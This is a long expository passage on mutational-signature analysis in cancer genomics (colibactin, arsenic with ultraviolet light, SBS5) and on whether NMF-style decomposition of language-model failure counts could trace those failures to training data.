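In the usual order of work, a program extracts signatures and researchers look for causes afterwards. Goossens, Tepeli and colleagues (2026), in *Etiology-guided mutational signature learning from DNA repair knockouts in cell lines*, give the program the causes from the start. Their method, supervised NMF, uses Zou and colleagues' knockout cells, with a label on each sample for the repair pathway that the knockout disabled. The program minimises

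$$L = L_{\text{fit}} + w\,L_{\text{label}}.$$

The first term is the squared error between the observed spectra and the product of signatures and activities. The second term measures how badly a simple classifier predicts the labels from the activities. If $w$ is zero, the method is ordinary NMF with a separate classifier. A larger $w$ moves the activities towards values that distinguish one repair defect from another, and the signatures then change to fit the new activities.

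This could help to choose between solutions that fit equally well, since solutions with the same $L_{\text{fit}}$ can have different values of $L_{\text{label}}$. But the program tends to find signatures that separate the labelled groups, and these needn't be the true signatures. If every sample with a certain defect also shared an incidental feature of the experiment, that feature would help to predict the label and could end up in the signature.

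Goossens and colleagues had to consider this kind of problem. Even their control cells had many C>A changes, some of which come from growing cells in culture, and some of the repair genes act on the damage that causes C>A changes. They repeated the analysis after subtracting the control pattern, and advise caution about the C>A part of signatures for base excision repair, the pathway that includes *OGG1* and *UNG*.

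The labels identified only the pathway and did not distinguish between genes within it. The program still found different patterns for different genes in base excision repair, which is a good sign. An earlier version of the method, from the master's thesis *Supervised Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Goossens, 2022), predicted the disabled pathway with an accuracy of 0.971.

Accuracy on cell lines is a limited test, however. In the 2026 paper, the test set has one real sample for each disabled gene and two controls, which the researchers resampled to make 1,000 samples per class. The copies differ by counting noise, but they lack the variation in patient, tissue and exposure history that makes tumours difficult to classify. Goossens and colleagues also applied the trained program to tumours and report high recall for those with repair defects, which is useful only if precision is also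 high.

### Colibactin in the gut

Some gut bacteria, including certain strains of *E. coli*, carry a group of genes called the *pks* island, which they need to make a toxin called colibactin. In a 2020 experiment, researchers repeatedly injected such bacteria into human intestinal organoids, which are small, hollow pieces of gut tissue grown in a dish. They injected other organoids with a nearly identical strain that couldn't make the active toxin. Only the toxin-producing strain left a distinctive pattern of mutations, which suggests that the toxin caused it rather than the infection itself. Researchers then found the same pattern in some colorectal cancers. COSMIC now lists it as two signatures, SBS88 for substitutions and ID18 for small insertions and deletions.

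In *Geographic and age variations in mutational processes in colorectal cancer*, Díaz-Gay, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) sequenced 981 tumours from 11 countries to look for these signatures. Colorectal cancer in people under 50 has become about twice as common in many countries over the past two decades, and nobody knows why. The researchers based their main analysis on 802 tumours with working DNA repair, because failed repair produces so many mutations that it hides other processes. Ninety-seven of the 802 came from patients under 50.

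The colibactin signatures SBS88 and ID18 were present, alone or together, in 169 of the 802 tumours (21%). SBS88 was 2.5 times as common in patients under 50 as in older patients, and ID18 was four times as common. A colibactin signature was 3.3 times as common in patients under 40 as in those over 70. Countries with more colorectal cancer tended to have more mutations from the two signatures, but the 11 countries studied differ in many ways besides their gut bacteria.

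One would expect patients with the signatures to carry the bacteria, but they were no more likely to than other patients. Díaz-Gay and colleagues searched the tumour samples for DNA from the *pks* island:

| | Bacterial genes found | Not found | Share with bacterial genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colibactin signature present | 21 | 148 | 12% |
| Colibactin signature absent | 82 | 549 | 13% |

The proposed explanation is timing. Earlier studies of healthy gut tissue suggest that colibactin can cause a burst of mutations in the first ten years of life and then stop. The bacteria could disappear, or new ones could arrive, in the decades before the cancer. In the tumours, colibactin mutations were more common among the early mutations, which fits this account. But the samples can't show which bacteria a patient had as a child, so the explanation remains untested. A single sample from an adult is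 also a poor test of whether colibactin causes the signatures. The organoid experiment tests that much more directly.

The signatures also suggest how colibactin might lead to cancer at a younger age. Most colorectal cancers begin with damage to the gene *APC*. If colibactin disabled one copy in childhood, the cell would be one step closer to cancer. In tumours with a colibactin signature, Díaz-Gay and colleagues attributed about 25% of the driver insertions and deletions in *APC* to ID18, and 15.5% of all *APC* driver mutations to ID18 and SBS88 together. These shares are estimates from Bayes' rule, as before.

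Other results fit this account less well. *APC* driver mutations were more common in older than in younger patients. Among tumours with a colibactin signature, the share of driver mutations attributed to colibactin was no higher in younger patients. Díaz-Gay and colleagues say they may have missed some drivers in younger patients, and they did not analyse diet, body weight or other lifestyle factors that might contribute.

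The association with age could have an even simpler explanation. People who developed cancer before 40 were mostly born decades later than those who developed it after 70. If childhood infection with these bacteria became more common over that time but had no effect on cancer, younger patients would still have the signature more often, and so would healthy people of their age. The study of 802 tumours can't rule this out because it has no healthy people for comparison.

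Díaz-Gay and colleagues propose sequencing normal gut tissue from young patients and from healthy people of the same age to check whether the patients have more colibactin mutations. They say that definitive evidence would come from preventing the infection in early life and finding that fewer people develop cancer. The organoid experiment is strong evidence that colibactin causes the mutations, but the claim that it causes early-onset cancer still rests on association.

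Population studies can also suggest what to test next. SBS89, whose cause is unknown, was present in nine of the 802 tumours, but was far more common in Argentina than elsewhere. Like the colibactin signatures, it appears in healthy gut tissue and seems to arise early in life. Díaz-Gay and colleagues suspect that another toxin from gut bacteria causes it, which researchers could look for in the laboratory.

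### Arsenic and ultraviolet light

Kucab and colleagues' 79 agents included a form of arsenic, which left no signature. Yet arsenic in drinking water increases the risk of skin cancer, especially in combination with sunlight. In *Arsenic is a potent co-mutagen of ultraviolet light*, Speer, Nandi and colleagues (2023) treated human skin cells with arsenic, ultraviolet light, both, or neither.

Arsenic alone did not increase the number of mutations. Ultraviolet light alone increased substitutions to 3.9 times the untreated level, and adding arsenic increased them by a further factor of 1.8. If we set the untreated level at 100, the results look like this:

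| Treatment | Substitutions if effects simply add | Substitutions observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| Arsenic | – | about 100 |
| Ultraviolet light | – | 390 |
| Both | about 390 | about 700 |

Ultraviolet light and arsenic together caused about 600 extra mutations. None of these would have occurred without ultraviolet light, and only 290 would have occurred without arsenic. By this measure, ultraviolet light is responsible for 100% of the extra mutations and arsenic for about 52%. The shares add up to more than 100% because many of the mutations needed both causes.

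The equation $M \approx PE$ can still describe these cells. The substitution pattern was nearly the same with and without arsenic (a similarity of 0.97), so refitting assigns more mutations to the ultraviolet signatures. The activity of an ultraviolet signature therefore no longer measures the effect of ultraviolet light alone. An analyst who saw only the counts would probably conclude that the cells had received more light.

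Speer and colleagues repeated the experiment in mice. Tumours from mice given both arsenic and ultraviolet light had about six times as many substitutions as tumours from mice given ultraviolet light alone, but the number of tumours per mouse rose by only 30%. Arsenic interferes with the proteins that remove ultraviolet damage, which probably explains both increases.

The combination also produced a new pattern, ID13, in which one T is deleted from a pair of Ts. ID13 occurred in cells and mouse tumours only after both treatments. Extraction would probably treat it as the signature of a third process, although there was no third agent. COSMIC attributes ID13 to ultraviolet light because it appears in human skin cancers, but on this evidence that attribution is incomplete.

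The experiments were small, however. Speer and colleagues sequenced two or three colonies of cells per treatment, and four mouse tumours from the ultraviolet group against three from the combined group. They then found ID13 in 16.5% of 302 basal cell skin cancers and 42% of 107 melanomas, but nobody had measured these patients' arsenic. In both cancers, the tumours with ID13 had many more ultraviolet mutations. Arsenic is unlikely to explain most of the melanomas with ID13, because Speer and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.1 million Americans, less than 1% of the population, have well water above the legal limit for arsenic. They acknowledge that other substances may act like arsenic, and decades of sunlight might also have effects that the experiments did not reproduce.

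DNA damage and repair seem to interact often. *Mutational signatures are jointly shaped by DNA damage and repair* sequenced 2,717 genomes of the worm *C. elegans*, using 11 mutagens and 53 strains with defective repair. Combining a mutagen with a repair defect changed the number or pattern of mutations in 41% of experiments. The same mutagen can therefore leave different signatures in two patients whose repair systems differ.

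### Whether SBS5 has one cause or many

SBS5 increases with age even in neurons, which don't divide. Its weak increase with smoking in the 2013 survey could have been a real second effect of smoke or an error in assigning mutations to signatures.

The knockout experiments gave an early hint about the origin of Signature 5. Removing either *EXO1* or *RNF168*, two genes with several roles in DNA repair, produced patterns that resembled the signature, with similarities of about 0.9. Zou and colleagues therefore suggested that it has a "complex origin" involving several kinds of damage and several repair pathways.

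*Collateral mutagenesis funnels multiple sources of DNA damage* (Spisak, de Manuel and Przeworski, 2025) proposes a way for many causes to produce one signature. When a cell repairs damaged DNA, it often cuts out a short stretch and fills the gap. If damage remains when the cell copies its genome, the cell may use special enzymes that can copy past it. In both cases, an enzyme called a polymerase builds new DNA around the damage and sometimes adds a wrong base at a healthy position nearby. The pattern of these errors depends on the polymerase, so if tobacco damage and ultraviolet damage lead the cell to use the same polymerase, they will leave the same signature near the damaged bases, even though their signatures at the damaged bases differ.

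A simple formula shows why this would fit neurons. Suppose damage comes in bursts, $f$ times a year, with $b$ damaged bases in each, and a repair adds a wrong base with probability $\epsilon$. After $t$ years, the expected number of mutations from repair errors is

$$n_{\text{errors}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon f b t.$$

The formula includes a factor of one half because about half of the mismatched bases become permanent mutations. If a cell repaired a million damaged bases and made one error in every 100,000 repairs, it would gain about five mutations. The formula doesn't include the rate of cell division, so these mutations can accumulate with age in cells that never divide. Damage that is still unrepaired when the cell copies its genome causes mutations only in dividing cells.

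The hypothesis predicts that SBS5 should increase along with the signatures of many different kinds of damage. Spisak and colleagues made 27 comparisons in tumours, covering 11 damage signatures and 14 cancer types, and 20 were statistically significant. Most kinds of mutation increase with age and cell division, so the researchers adjusted for age and for SBS1, which roughly tracks cell divisions. After the adjustment, 19 comparisons remained significant. These 19 results aren't independent, since several of the damage signatures come from the same cause, such as smoking.

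Evidence from healthy cells is stronger. In people who had smoked, the amount of SBS4 explained about 65% of the variation in SBS5 between lung cells and 58% between liver cells. The data include many cells from the same person, and the association remained when the researchers allowed for differences between people, so a person's diet or genes can't easily explain it.

Programs often assign mutations to the wrong flat signature, so some of the mutations counted under SBS5 could still belong to SBS4. Spisak and colleagues tested this with simulations, but the simulated correlations were weaker than the real ones. A second program also reproduced the main associations in tumours, except the one with chewing tobacco. Together with the results from healthy cells, these findings make a real second effect of smoking the better explanation of the 2013 finding. The evidence for oxidative damage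 is weaker, because SBS18 explained about 25% of the variation in SBS5 between colon cells, but only 4% after adjustment for age and SBS1.

The positions of mutations test the mechanism more directly. If a polymerase copies past a damaged base and then makes another error, the two mutations should be close together. In the lungs and livers of smokers, about 0.5% of mutations were in such clusters, with many pairs less than 100 bases apart. When one mutation in a pair looked like tobacco damage, the other tended to be on the side expected from the direction of copying. But clusters are too rare to account for all of SBS5, and they were about as common in non-smokers and in neurons, where copying past damage should be rare.

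Spisak and colleagues therefore think that errors during repair contribute too. They compared the number of mutations in each part of the genome with how quickly cells repair it. Mutations from unrepaired damage should be rarest where repair is fastest, while the number of mutations from repair errors should depend much less on repair speed. In smokers, SBS4 was almost absent from the fastest-repaired regions, but SBS5 was not. Repair speed explained 50% of the variation in SBS5 across the genome in colon cells, which divide often, and only 1% in neurons. From these patterns, the researchers estimate that repair errors and copying past damage each cause about half of SBS5 in smokers' lungs and livers.

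Spisak and colleagues argue against the rival view that SBS5 is a mixture of several unrelated processes that happen in most cells and that programs have failed to separate. First, even in cell types with many mutations and varied exposures, SBS5 doesn't split into smaller signatures, whereas SBS40 does. Second, it accumulates at very different rates, from about 0.3 mutations a year per single copy of the genome in developing egg cells to about 15 in glia, the supporting cells of the brain. Third, SBS5 is more common in active regions of the genome in neurons but less common there in glia. If SBS5 were a mixture, its parts would have to speed up, slow down and change location together.

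The failure to split is weak evidence, because no program can separate processes that always occur in the same proportions. The other two replies are more persuasive, since unrelated processes would be unlikely to keep the same proportions across such different cells. They are weaker against a mixture of related processes. If the total amount of damage in a cell controlled several polymerases, their errors might rise and fall together. Spisak and colleagues mention inflammation as another possible common step, since many kinds of damage cause it.

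Under both views, SBS5 can come from many kinds of damage. The views differ on whether the damage passes through one shared step or several separate ones. Either way, a large amount of SBS5 isn't enough to identify what damaged a person's DNA, and counting only SBS4 would underestimate how many mutations smoking causes.

Experiments could settle much of the disagreement, but the results so far are mixed. Breast cancer cells without REV1, a polymerase that copies past damage, have less SBS5, as the hypothesis predicts. Some mutagens increase SBS5 in mice or cell lines and others don't, which Spisak and colleagues attribute to differences in the repair pathways that cells use. They haven't identified the shared polymerase, though they name three candidates. If one of them is responsible, removing it should reduce SBS5 after several unrelated kinds of damage. Removing any single polymerase should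 instead reduce only part of SBS5 and leave a different pattern if the signature is a mixture.

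## Whether model failures fit the assumptions of the mutation model

The cases of arsenic and SBS5 show that tumours only roughly obey the equation $M \approx PE$. The equation is still useful because every substitution fits one of 96 classes, most tumours have thousands of mutations, and selection has had little effect on which mutations are present. NMF returns signatures for any table of non-negative counts, so signatures extracted from model failures can point to training causes only if the failures also come close to meeting the mutation model's assumptions.

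### The failure table

A failure table would show many failure spectra side by side, all counted over the same prompts. Each row would be a class of failure, and each column would be a model, a checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) or a group of users.

A search in December 2026 found no published study that applied NMF to a table like this to infer training causes. The closest work it found, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), scored 60 models on 44 tasks and reduced the scores to eight factors, such as long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. The paper interprets the factors as skills and doesn't try to trace them to training data. It also uses factor analysis, which allows negative entries and whose factors can be rotated into others that fit equally well.

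Other researchers have decomposed different kinds of data, not counts of failures. *ModelDiff* (2022) starts from estimates of how each training example affects a model's output on each test example, and looks for groups of training examples that one learning algorithm uses and another doesn't. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) applies a partly non-negative factorisation to activity inside the network.

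### Sorting failures into classes

The 96 substitution classes cover every possible substitution without overlapping, but researchers have to invent the classes for model failures. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of language models in Korean, sorted 5,808 wrong answers into 13 types. Only one answer fitted none of them, but 650 ended up in a group called "other errors", which includes invalid outputs and defective questions, so some of these may not be model failures. The wrong answers were also all to benchmark questions, and a model in ordinary use can fail in ways that no benchmark anticipates, such as treating a parent's worried message as a riddle.

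One answer can contain several failures, but *KLEAR* gives each answer a primary type, and *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) counts only the first major error. These rules keep the table simple, but counting one failure can leave another uncounted. Even without such a rule, some failures prevent others. Suppose one data set makes a model refuse 600 of 1,000 prompts, and another makes it write unneeded code for 500, independently of the first. A refusal contains no code, so a model trained on both would write unneeded code only about 200 times. Mutations rarely prevent one another in this way, because they are spread thinly over some three billion positions.

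Failures can be classified by fixed rules when a program can check the answers. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, puts every answer with a wrong judgment in one class, even if it has other faults. If all the judgments are right, the answer counts as incomplete when required items are missing, and as an ordering error when only their order is wrong. Anyone who applies these rules will get the same counts. For most failures in conversation, a person or another language model has to choose the class, and a different judge may produce different counts. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) had a second language model relabel groups of failures. Most of the disagreement was over whether a group showed faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, a distinction that matters a lot when looking for a training cause.

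### When two data sets interact

Suppose a developer trains copies of one model on data set A, data set B or both, and gives each copy 1,000 prompts. A model trained on neither makes none of these errors. The table shows the counts for each data set alone, their sum, and three other results that training on both might produce:

| Class | A alone | B alone | Sum of A and B | More rebuttals | New refusals | Corrective data added |
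|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rebuttal | 10 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 25 |
| Unneeded code | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Signature A is (1/3, 2/3, 0) with an activity of 30, and signature B is (1, 0, 0) with an activity of 40. If the effects add, refitting the combined model recovers both activities exactly.

Now suppose that the two data sets together produce 90 false rebuttals. Only A causes unneeded code, so the 20 code failures set A's activity at 30, which includes 10 rebuttals. The fit assigns the other 80 rebuttals to B. This matches the counts perfectly but doubles B's estimated activity, although the developer used the same amount of B as before. In an ablation, removing B would leave 30 of the 110 failures, so it would prevent 80, the number the fit assigns to B. Removing A would leave 40, so it would prevent 70, but the fit assigns only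 30 to A. A developer who relied on the fit would underestimate the benefit of removing A by more than half.

Similarly, according to *Mutational signatures of DNA mismatch repair deficiency*, losing the gene *pole-4* alone doesn't raise the mutation rate in worms, because mismatch repair fixes the extra copying errors. In worms that lack the mismatch repair gene *pms-2*, losing *pole-4* raises an already high rate two- to threefold.

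In the "new refusals" column, A and B account for all the rebuttals and code but none of the 30 refusals. Fitting the column requires a third signature, (0, 0, 1). No third data set teaches the model to refuse, but an analyst would naturally look for one. The best clue would be that this signature appears only in models trained on both A and B, but the analyst would have to know what each model was trained on to notice this.

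Cancer researchers have had this problem with real signatures. Cells have two defences against copying errors. The polymerase proofreads its own work, and mismatch repair fixes errors that remain. *Distinct mutational signatures characterize concurrent loss of polymerase proofreading and mismatch repair* (Haradhvala, Kim and colleagues, 2018) studied 531 endometrial tumours, of which 15 had signs of both defects. The signatures of lost proofreading accounted for less than 20% of the mutations in 12 of the 15, and the signatures of lost mismatch repair also accounted for less than 20% in 12 of the 15. Most of these tumours instead had two other signatures, which together closely matched COSMIC's Signature 14. That signature had no known cause at the time and had looked like the product of an undiscovered process. It came from the loss of both defences, probably because either one can fix certain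 errors, so those errors build up only when both are missing.

An experiment with engineered human cells supports this. *Explosive mutation accumulation triggered by heterozygous human Pol ε proofreading-deficiency* reports that cells with both defects rapidly accumulated mutations in a distinctive pattern, and that restoring mismatch repair stopped the rapid accumulation. The equivalent test here would be to remove A or B and see whether the refusals disappear.

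The last column shows the effect of a corrective data set that halves every count. NMF can't represent it as a cause, because activities can't be negative and the proportions haven't changed. The fit gives A an activity of 15 and B an activity of 20, as if the developer had used half as much of each. If every model in the table had received the corrective data, the counts would not reveal it. DNA repair can be just as hard to detect. *Mutational signatures are jointly shaped by DNA damage and repair* found that one repair pathway in worms prevents up to 99% of the point mutations from some mutagens, almost evenly across the classes. Losing that pathway can therefore greatly increase the number of mutations while barely changing their pattern.

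### Changing the equation

A model that doesn't assume addition can handle some of these cases. Weine, Carbonetto and colleagues (2026), in *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods*, propose a version of NMF with an extra setting, $c$. If causes A and B alone would produce $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ failures of some class, the number $\lambda_{AB}$ that they produce together satisfies

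$$1+\frac{\lambda_{AB}}{c} = \left(1+\frac{\lambda_A}{c}\right)\left(1+\frac{\lambda_B}{c}\right).$$

This is almost the same as adding when $c$ is very large, and closer to multiplying when $c$ is small. With $c = 10$, the example gives (1 + 1)(1 + 4) = 10 for rebuttals, so $\lambda_{AB}$ is 90, and (1 + 2)(1 + 0) = 3 for unneeded code, so $\lambda_{AB}$ is 20. The new equation therefore fits the "more rebuttals" column exactly, with A and B at their original strengths.

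The ordinary equation also fits that column exactly, with B at double strength, so the counts don't show which explanation is right. In tests on real data, Weine and colleagues found that the choice of equation can substantially change the results. Their version of the equation can't explain the new refusals either, because two zeros still combine to give zero, and it has no negative contributions to represent the corrective data.

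The effects of different data sets on failure rates may not usually add. *SkillEval* (2026) describes a problem about trading books that requires two skills. Models with both skills solve it 74% of the time, while models with only one solve it 22–33% of the time. Lacking one skill therefore raises the failure rate by at least 41 percentage points, from 26% to at least 67%. If these effects added, a model lacking both skills would fail more than 100% of the time. Data sets presumably affect failures partly by teaching skills, and Murray and colleagues' retraining experiments suggest that data sets interact too. Addition is probably a better approximation when failures are rare and each data set affects different prompts.

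### Whether a cause keeps the same signature

The mutation model also assumes that a cause produces the same proportions of failures wherever it acts, but these proportions depend on the prompts. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) classified models' failures on problems about cause and effect. On problems similar to the training data, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning mostly misidentified the type of task or chose the wrong variables to adjust for. On a more complex set, most of its failures were labelled "Unexpected". A model trained by reinforcement learning had the same two most common types of failure throughout, so some causes may have steadier signatures than others.

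Using the same prompts for every model avoids this problem when the table's columns are models or checkpoints, but not when they are groups of users, because different groups ask different things. If one data set teaches a model to answer formal language with code, lawyers will see more unneeded code than teenagers using the same model. A table with user groups as columns could easily produce a signature of formal writing that looks like a training cause.

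Later training can also change a signature. Murray and colleagues found preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen failures learned in supervised fine-tuning. If reinforcement learning changed the frequency of every class of failure by the same factor, only the signature's activity would change. If it removed the unneeded code but left the false rebuttals, data set A's signature would be different after reinforcement learning. Mutational signatures also vary somewhat between organs, but a developer can change a model's behaviour much more selectively than an organ is likely to change a mutational process.

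### Released models as samples

Thousands of downloadable models could fill the table, but many are modified versions of one another, and others share training data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

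Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation between their errors only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families.

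NMF relies on some failures rising and falling together, so correlation alone isn't a problem. But models in the same family share an architecture, pretraining data and often much of their post-training, so a signature that is strong in one family could come from any of these. Adding 50 more models from that family would provide little independent evidence, like adding 50 metastases from one patient. For NMF to have a unique solution, each cause generally also has to be absent from some models. If nearly every developer trains on similar web text, there are few models without it to compare against.

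The largest pattern in models' shared errors may come from the answer format rather than from knowledge or training data. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same 500 multiple-choice questions and looked for questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letter and not the question. It depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" for 81% of its answers. After Ali corrected for letters, most of the remaining structure was tied to two pairs of near-duplicate models. Sequencing errors can similarly create false mutational signatures, but cancer researchers have had years to catalogue these errors.

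### How many failures are enough

*Multinomial belief networks for healthcare data* (2023) reports about 85 million mutations in the 2020 catalogue's whole genomes, or roughly 18,000 per patient, though hypermutated tumours raise the average. By comparison, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built their list of 17 failure classes from a sample of about 7,000 failures by 83 models. The average is about 84 failures per model, or five per model in each class. Under the Poisson model, a count of five typically varies by more than two by chance alone, so flat or similar signatures would be very hard to separate.

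A shortage of data is the easiest problem to fix. A tumour has a limited number of mutations, but a researcher can always give a model more prompts, as long as the prompts are different. If a model answers one question 20 times and fails every time, that is closer to one observation than to 20.

Failures also tend to cluster within answers. Some *ArgGYM* problems ask a model to judge several claims. If errors were independent, the chance of judging every claim correctly would be the product of the chances for each one, or 33% for five claims at 80% accuracy. In 45 of the 47 comparisons where a model solved any problems, it solved more than this calculation predicted, up to 12.5 times as many, so the errors must have been concentrated in fewer answers. Such clustering can make counts vary more than the Poisson model allows, and in tumour studies this extra variation leads many programs to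 report too many signatures.

### Failures that developers have already fixed

Selection has removed few mutations from tumours, but developers look for failures before releasing a model and retrain it to remove those they find. The failures that remain are the ones they missed, couldn't fix or thought unimportant.

This can make one cause look like another. Suppose a developer trains a model on data set A, notices the unneeded code, and removes 90% of it. The counts change from (10, 20, 0) to (10, 2, 0), and their cosine similarity to signature B rises from 0.45 to 0.98. Refitting would assign nine of the 12 remaining failures to B, although the developer never used B.

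User reports are also selective. Murray and colleagues note that developers usually discover the full range of failures only after release, from the accumulated experience of many users. But users will notice a refusal at once and may never notice a false statement. They may also stop giving a model tasks they have found it does badly, which lowers the number of reported failures without improving the model.

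Automated searches can find more failures, but they don't give comparable counts. Murray and colleagues' program runs a separate search for each combination of failure and model, looking for prompts that trigger that failure, and collects 75 outputs. In the searches for refusals, 100% of the outputs from Haiku 4.5 were faulty, compared with 1% of those from Opus 4.5. These percentages partly depend on how well each search worked. To make a failure table, a researcher would have to pool the prompts from all the searches and give the whole set to every model.

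### The best case for the method

Developers could meet the assumptions much more closely by training many copies of one pretrained model on different, recorded mixtures of the same data sets. The amount of each data set would vary independently of the others and would be zero in some mixtures. Every copy would answer the same large set of prompts, and the same judge would classify the failures. Ali found that sharing a random seed across questions can create false patterns, so each answer would need its own seed. A researcher could then run NMF on the failure counts without seeing the mixtures, and check afterwards whether the activities matched the amounts of data.

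Saving many checkpoints from one training run would take less compute, but would be much less informative. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints and found that models' behaviour changes in very similar ways during pretraining, even when the training data differ. A table of successive checkpoints might therefore mainly show how long each had trained. It would be better to train copies on different data mixtures and compare them at the same stage of training.

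Once the mixtures are known, however, regression is a more direct method than NMF. Let $d_{kg}$ be the amount of data set $k$ in model $g$. The expected number of failures of class $i$ is then

$$\lambda_{ig} = b_i + \sum_k a_{ik}d_{kg} + \sum_{k<l} c_{ikl}d_{kg}d_{lg}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the number of failures without any of the data sets, $a_{ik}$ is the effect of one unit of data set $k$ alone, and $c_{ikl}$ is the extra effect of combining data sets $k$ and $l$. In the invented example, with one unit of each data set, the interaction between A and B is 40 for rebuttals in the first case and 30 for refusals in the second. The corrective data set has no effect alone, but it can now be detected through its negative interactions with A and B.

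Similarly, the researchers in the worm study knew the dose of each mutagen and which repair gene each worm lacked, so they could estimate interactions directly. Among 141,004 mutations in treated worms with defective repair, they attributed 54% to the mutagens alone, 26% to the repair defects alone and 23% to combinations of the two. The shares total 103% because other combinations prevented about 3%. The researchers found similar interactions hard to detect in human cancers, because nobody knew the patients' full history of exposures and repair defects.

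The number of training runs needed grows quickly with the number of data sets. Ten data sets have 45 possible pairs, so the equation has 56 unknowns for each class of failure and needs at least 56 different mixtures, before any repeats to measure chance variation. That many runs is more realistic for short fine-tuning of small models than for the largest models.

A researcher who has a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may not need the model's failures to estimate the mixture. *WARP* (2026) estimates it from the weights alone, and one version of the method had a mean absolute error of 0.117 on GPT-2-Small. But knowing the mixture doesn't reveal which part of it caused a particular failure.

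NMF would be most useful for finding causes that nobody thought to record. The amounts in the regression describe whole data sets, while a failure may come from a few hundred unusual examples in one of them. If those examples were in only some of the copies, NMF might find a signature whose activity matched none of the recorded amounts. Developers could then check what else those copies had in common.

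## Patterns across released models

Few researchers can train dozens of copies of a model on recorded mixtures of data. Most have to study models that companies have already released, much as cancer researchers study the tumours that patients happen to have. They can compare these models' failures, and sometimes their weights, but can't control how the models were trained.

### Sorting failures with a judge model

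Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used a program called ErrorMap to produce ErrorAtlas, their list of 17 failure classes. The program shows a judge model the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and correct answers from other models. The judge lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and writes a short label for the first major error. A language model then groups thousands of these labels into classes, revising the classes with each new batch, and assigns every label to one of them.

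One benchmark question asked for every solution of a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive integers. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found (10, 10, 1) and its two reorderings, but put only one of the three in its final answer. The judge labeled this an incomplete solution set, which describes the failure well but does not identify its cause. The model might have been trained on many problems with a single solution, or with a reward that checked only whether the final answer was valid.

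Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that ErrorMap extracts a model's "failure signature", meaning the mix of errors it makes. In the terms used for tumours, this mix is a failure spectrum. It may combine the effects of many data sets, and ErrorMap doesn't try to separate those effects.

These spectra differ between models. On the same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Haiku was more prone to logical errors than the other models shown, and Mixtral 8x22B was more prone to computation errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer computation errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash. A developer who knew how Google had built the two Gemini models might find this a useful clue, but an outsider can't tell which of the many differences between them caused the gap.

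The counts also depend on the judge. A second model accepted about 91% of the judge's analyses, but checking an explanation is easier than producing one, and a believable explanation may still be wrong. When the researchers reworded the judge's instructions, the new labels had an average similarity of only 0.53 to the old ones. Much of the difference was in wording. Of 100 pairs of labels that the researchers checked by hand, 45% expressed the same idea, 30% differed only in how specific they were, and 25% named different errors. Some of those different errors would still fall into the same broad class, so the final counts may be more reliable than the labels.

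When the researchers repeated the procedure with reworded instructions and a larger sample, they recovered 88% of the classes. With a smaller judge and half the original sample, they recovered only 52%, though these included eight of the ten most common. Anyone comparing models should therefore use the same judge and list of classes for every model.

### Grouping tasks by the models that fail them

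Saban's FailureScope groups tasks mainly by which models fail them, with a small weight on the task's text. This approach resembles extraction more than ErrorMap's does. Saban tested 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of the strongest models failed. The program sorted these into 25 clusters, most of which mixed tasks from different benchmarks.

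To test the clusters, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the others, and predicted which clusters the missing model would mostly fail. Predictions based on the most similar remaining model had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the models. AUC is the probability that a cluster the model fails gets a higher predicted risk than one it passes, so random guessing would score 0.5.

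Similar models therefore tend to have similar weaknesses. But the 18 models include close relatives, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and some of the success may come from predicting one relative from another. When Saban used the five most similar models, the AUC ranged from 0.51 for Yi-34B to 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini. The difference could be due to these close relatives or to the sparser data for older open models, which is Saban's explanation.

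Missing data are a serious problem here. Twelve of the 18 models had no results for three of the six benchmarks. Saban reports that 55.2% of entries were missing. He filled each gap with that model's average, so every task in those three benchmarks has the same filled-in values for at least 12 of the 18 models. The tasks therefore look alike partly because they lack the same data.

The scoring may also be faulty. Saban classes 836 of the 1,253 tasks as universal failures, and 809 of these come from MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and MBPP (a set of short, basic Python exercises). By that count, every frontier model in the comparison failed the same 453 of the 500 MBPP exercises. Strong models usually do well on such exercises, so a scoring error seems more likely than a shared weakness. If so, much of the table is an artefact, like the T>G signature that came from misread DNA.

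Saban used a permutation test to check whether the clusters could be due to chance. The test shuffles each model's results across tasks, which keeps the model's pass rate but breaks any link with other models' results. The real table had a silhouette width of 0.14 in this run, and none of the 1,000 shuffled tables, which averaged −0.085, came close. So the models' results are clearly related. But some tasks are harder than others, and shuffling removes that pattern too, so the test doesn't show that there are 25 separate weaknesses. Saban also kept the original clusters fixed instead of finding new ones in each shuffled table, which gave the real table an advantage.

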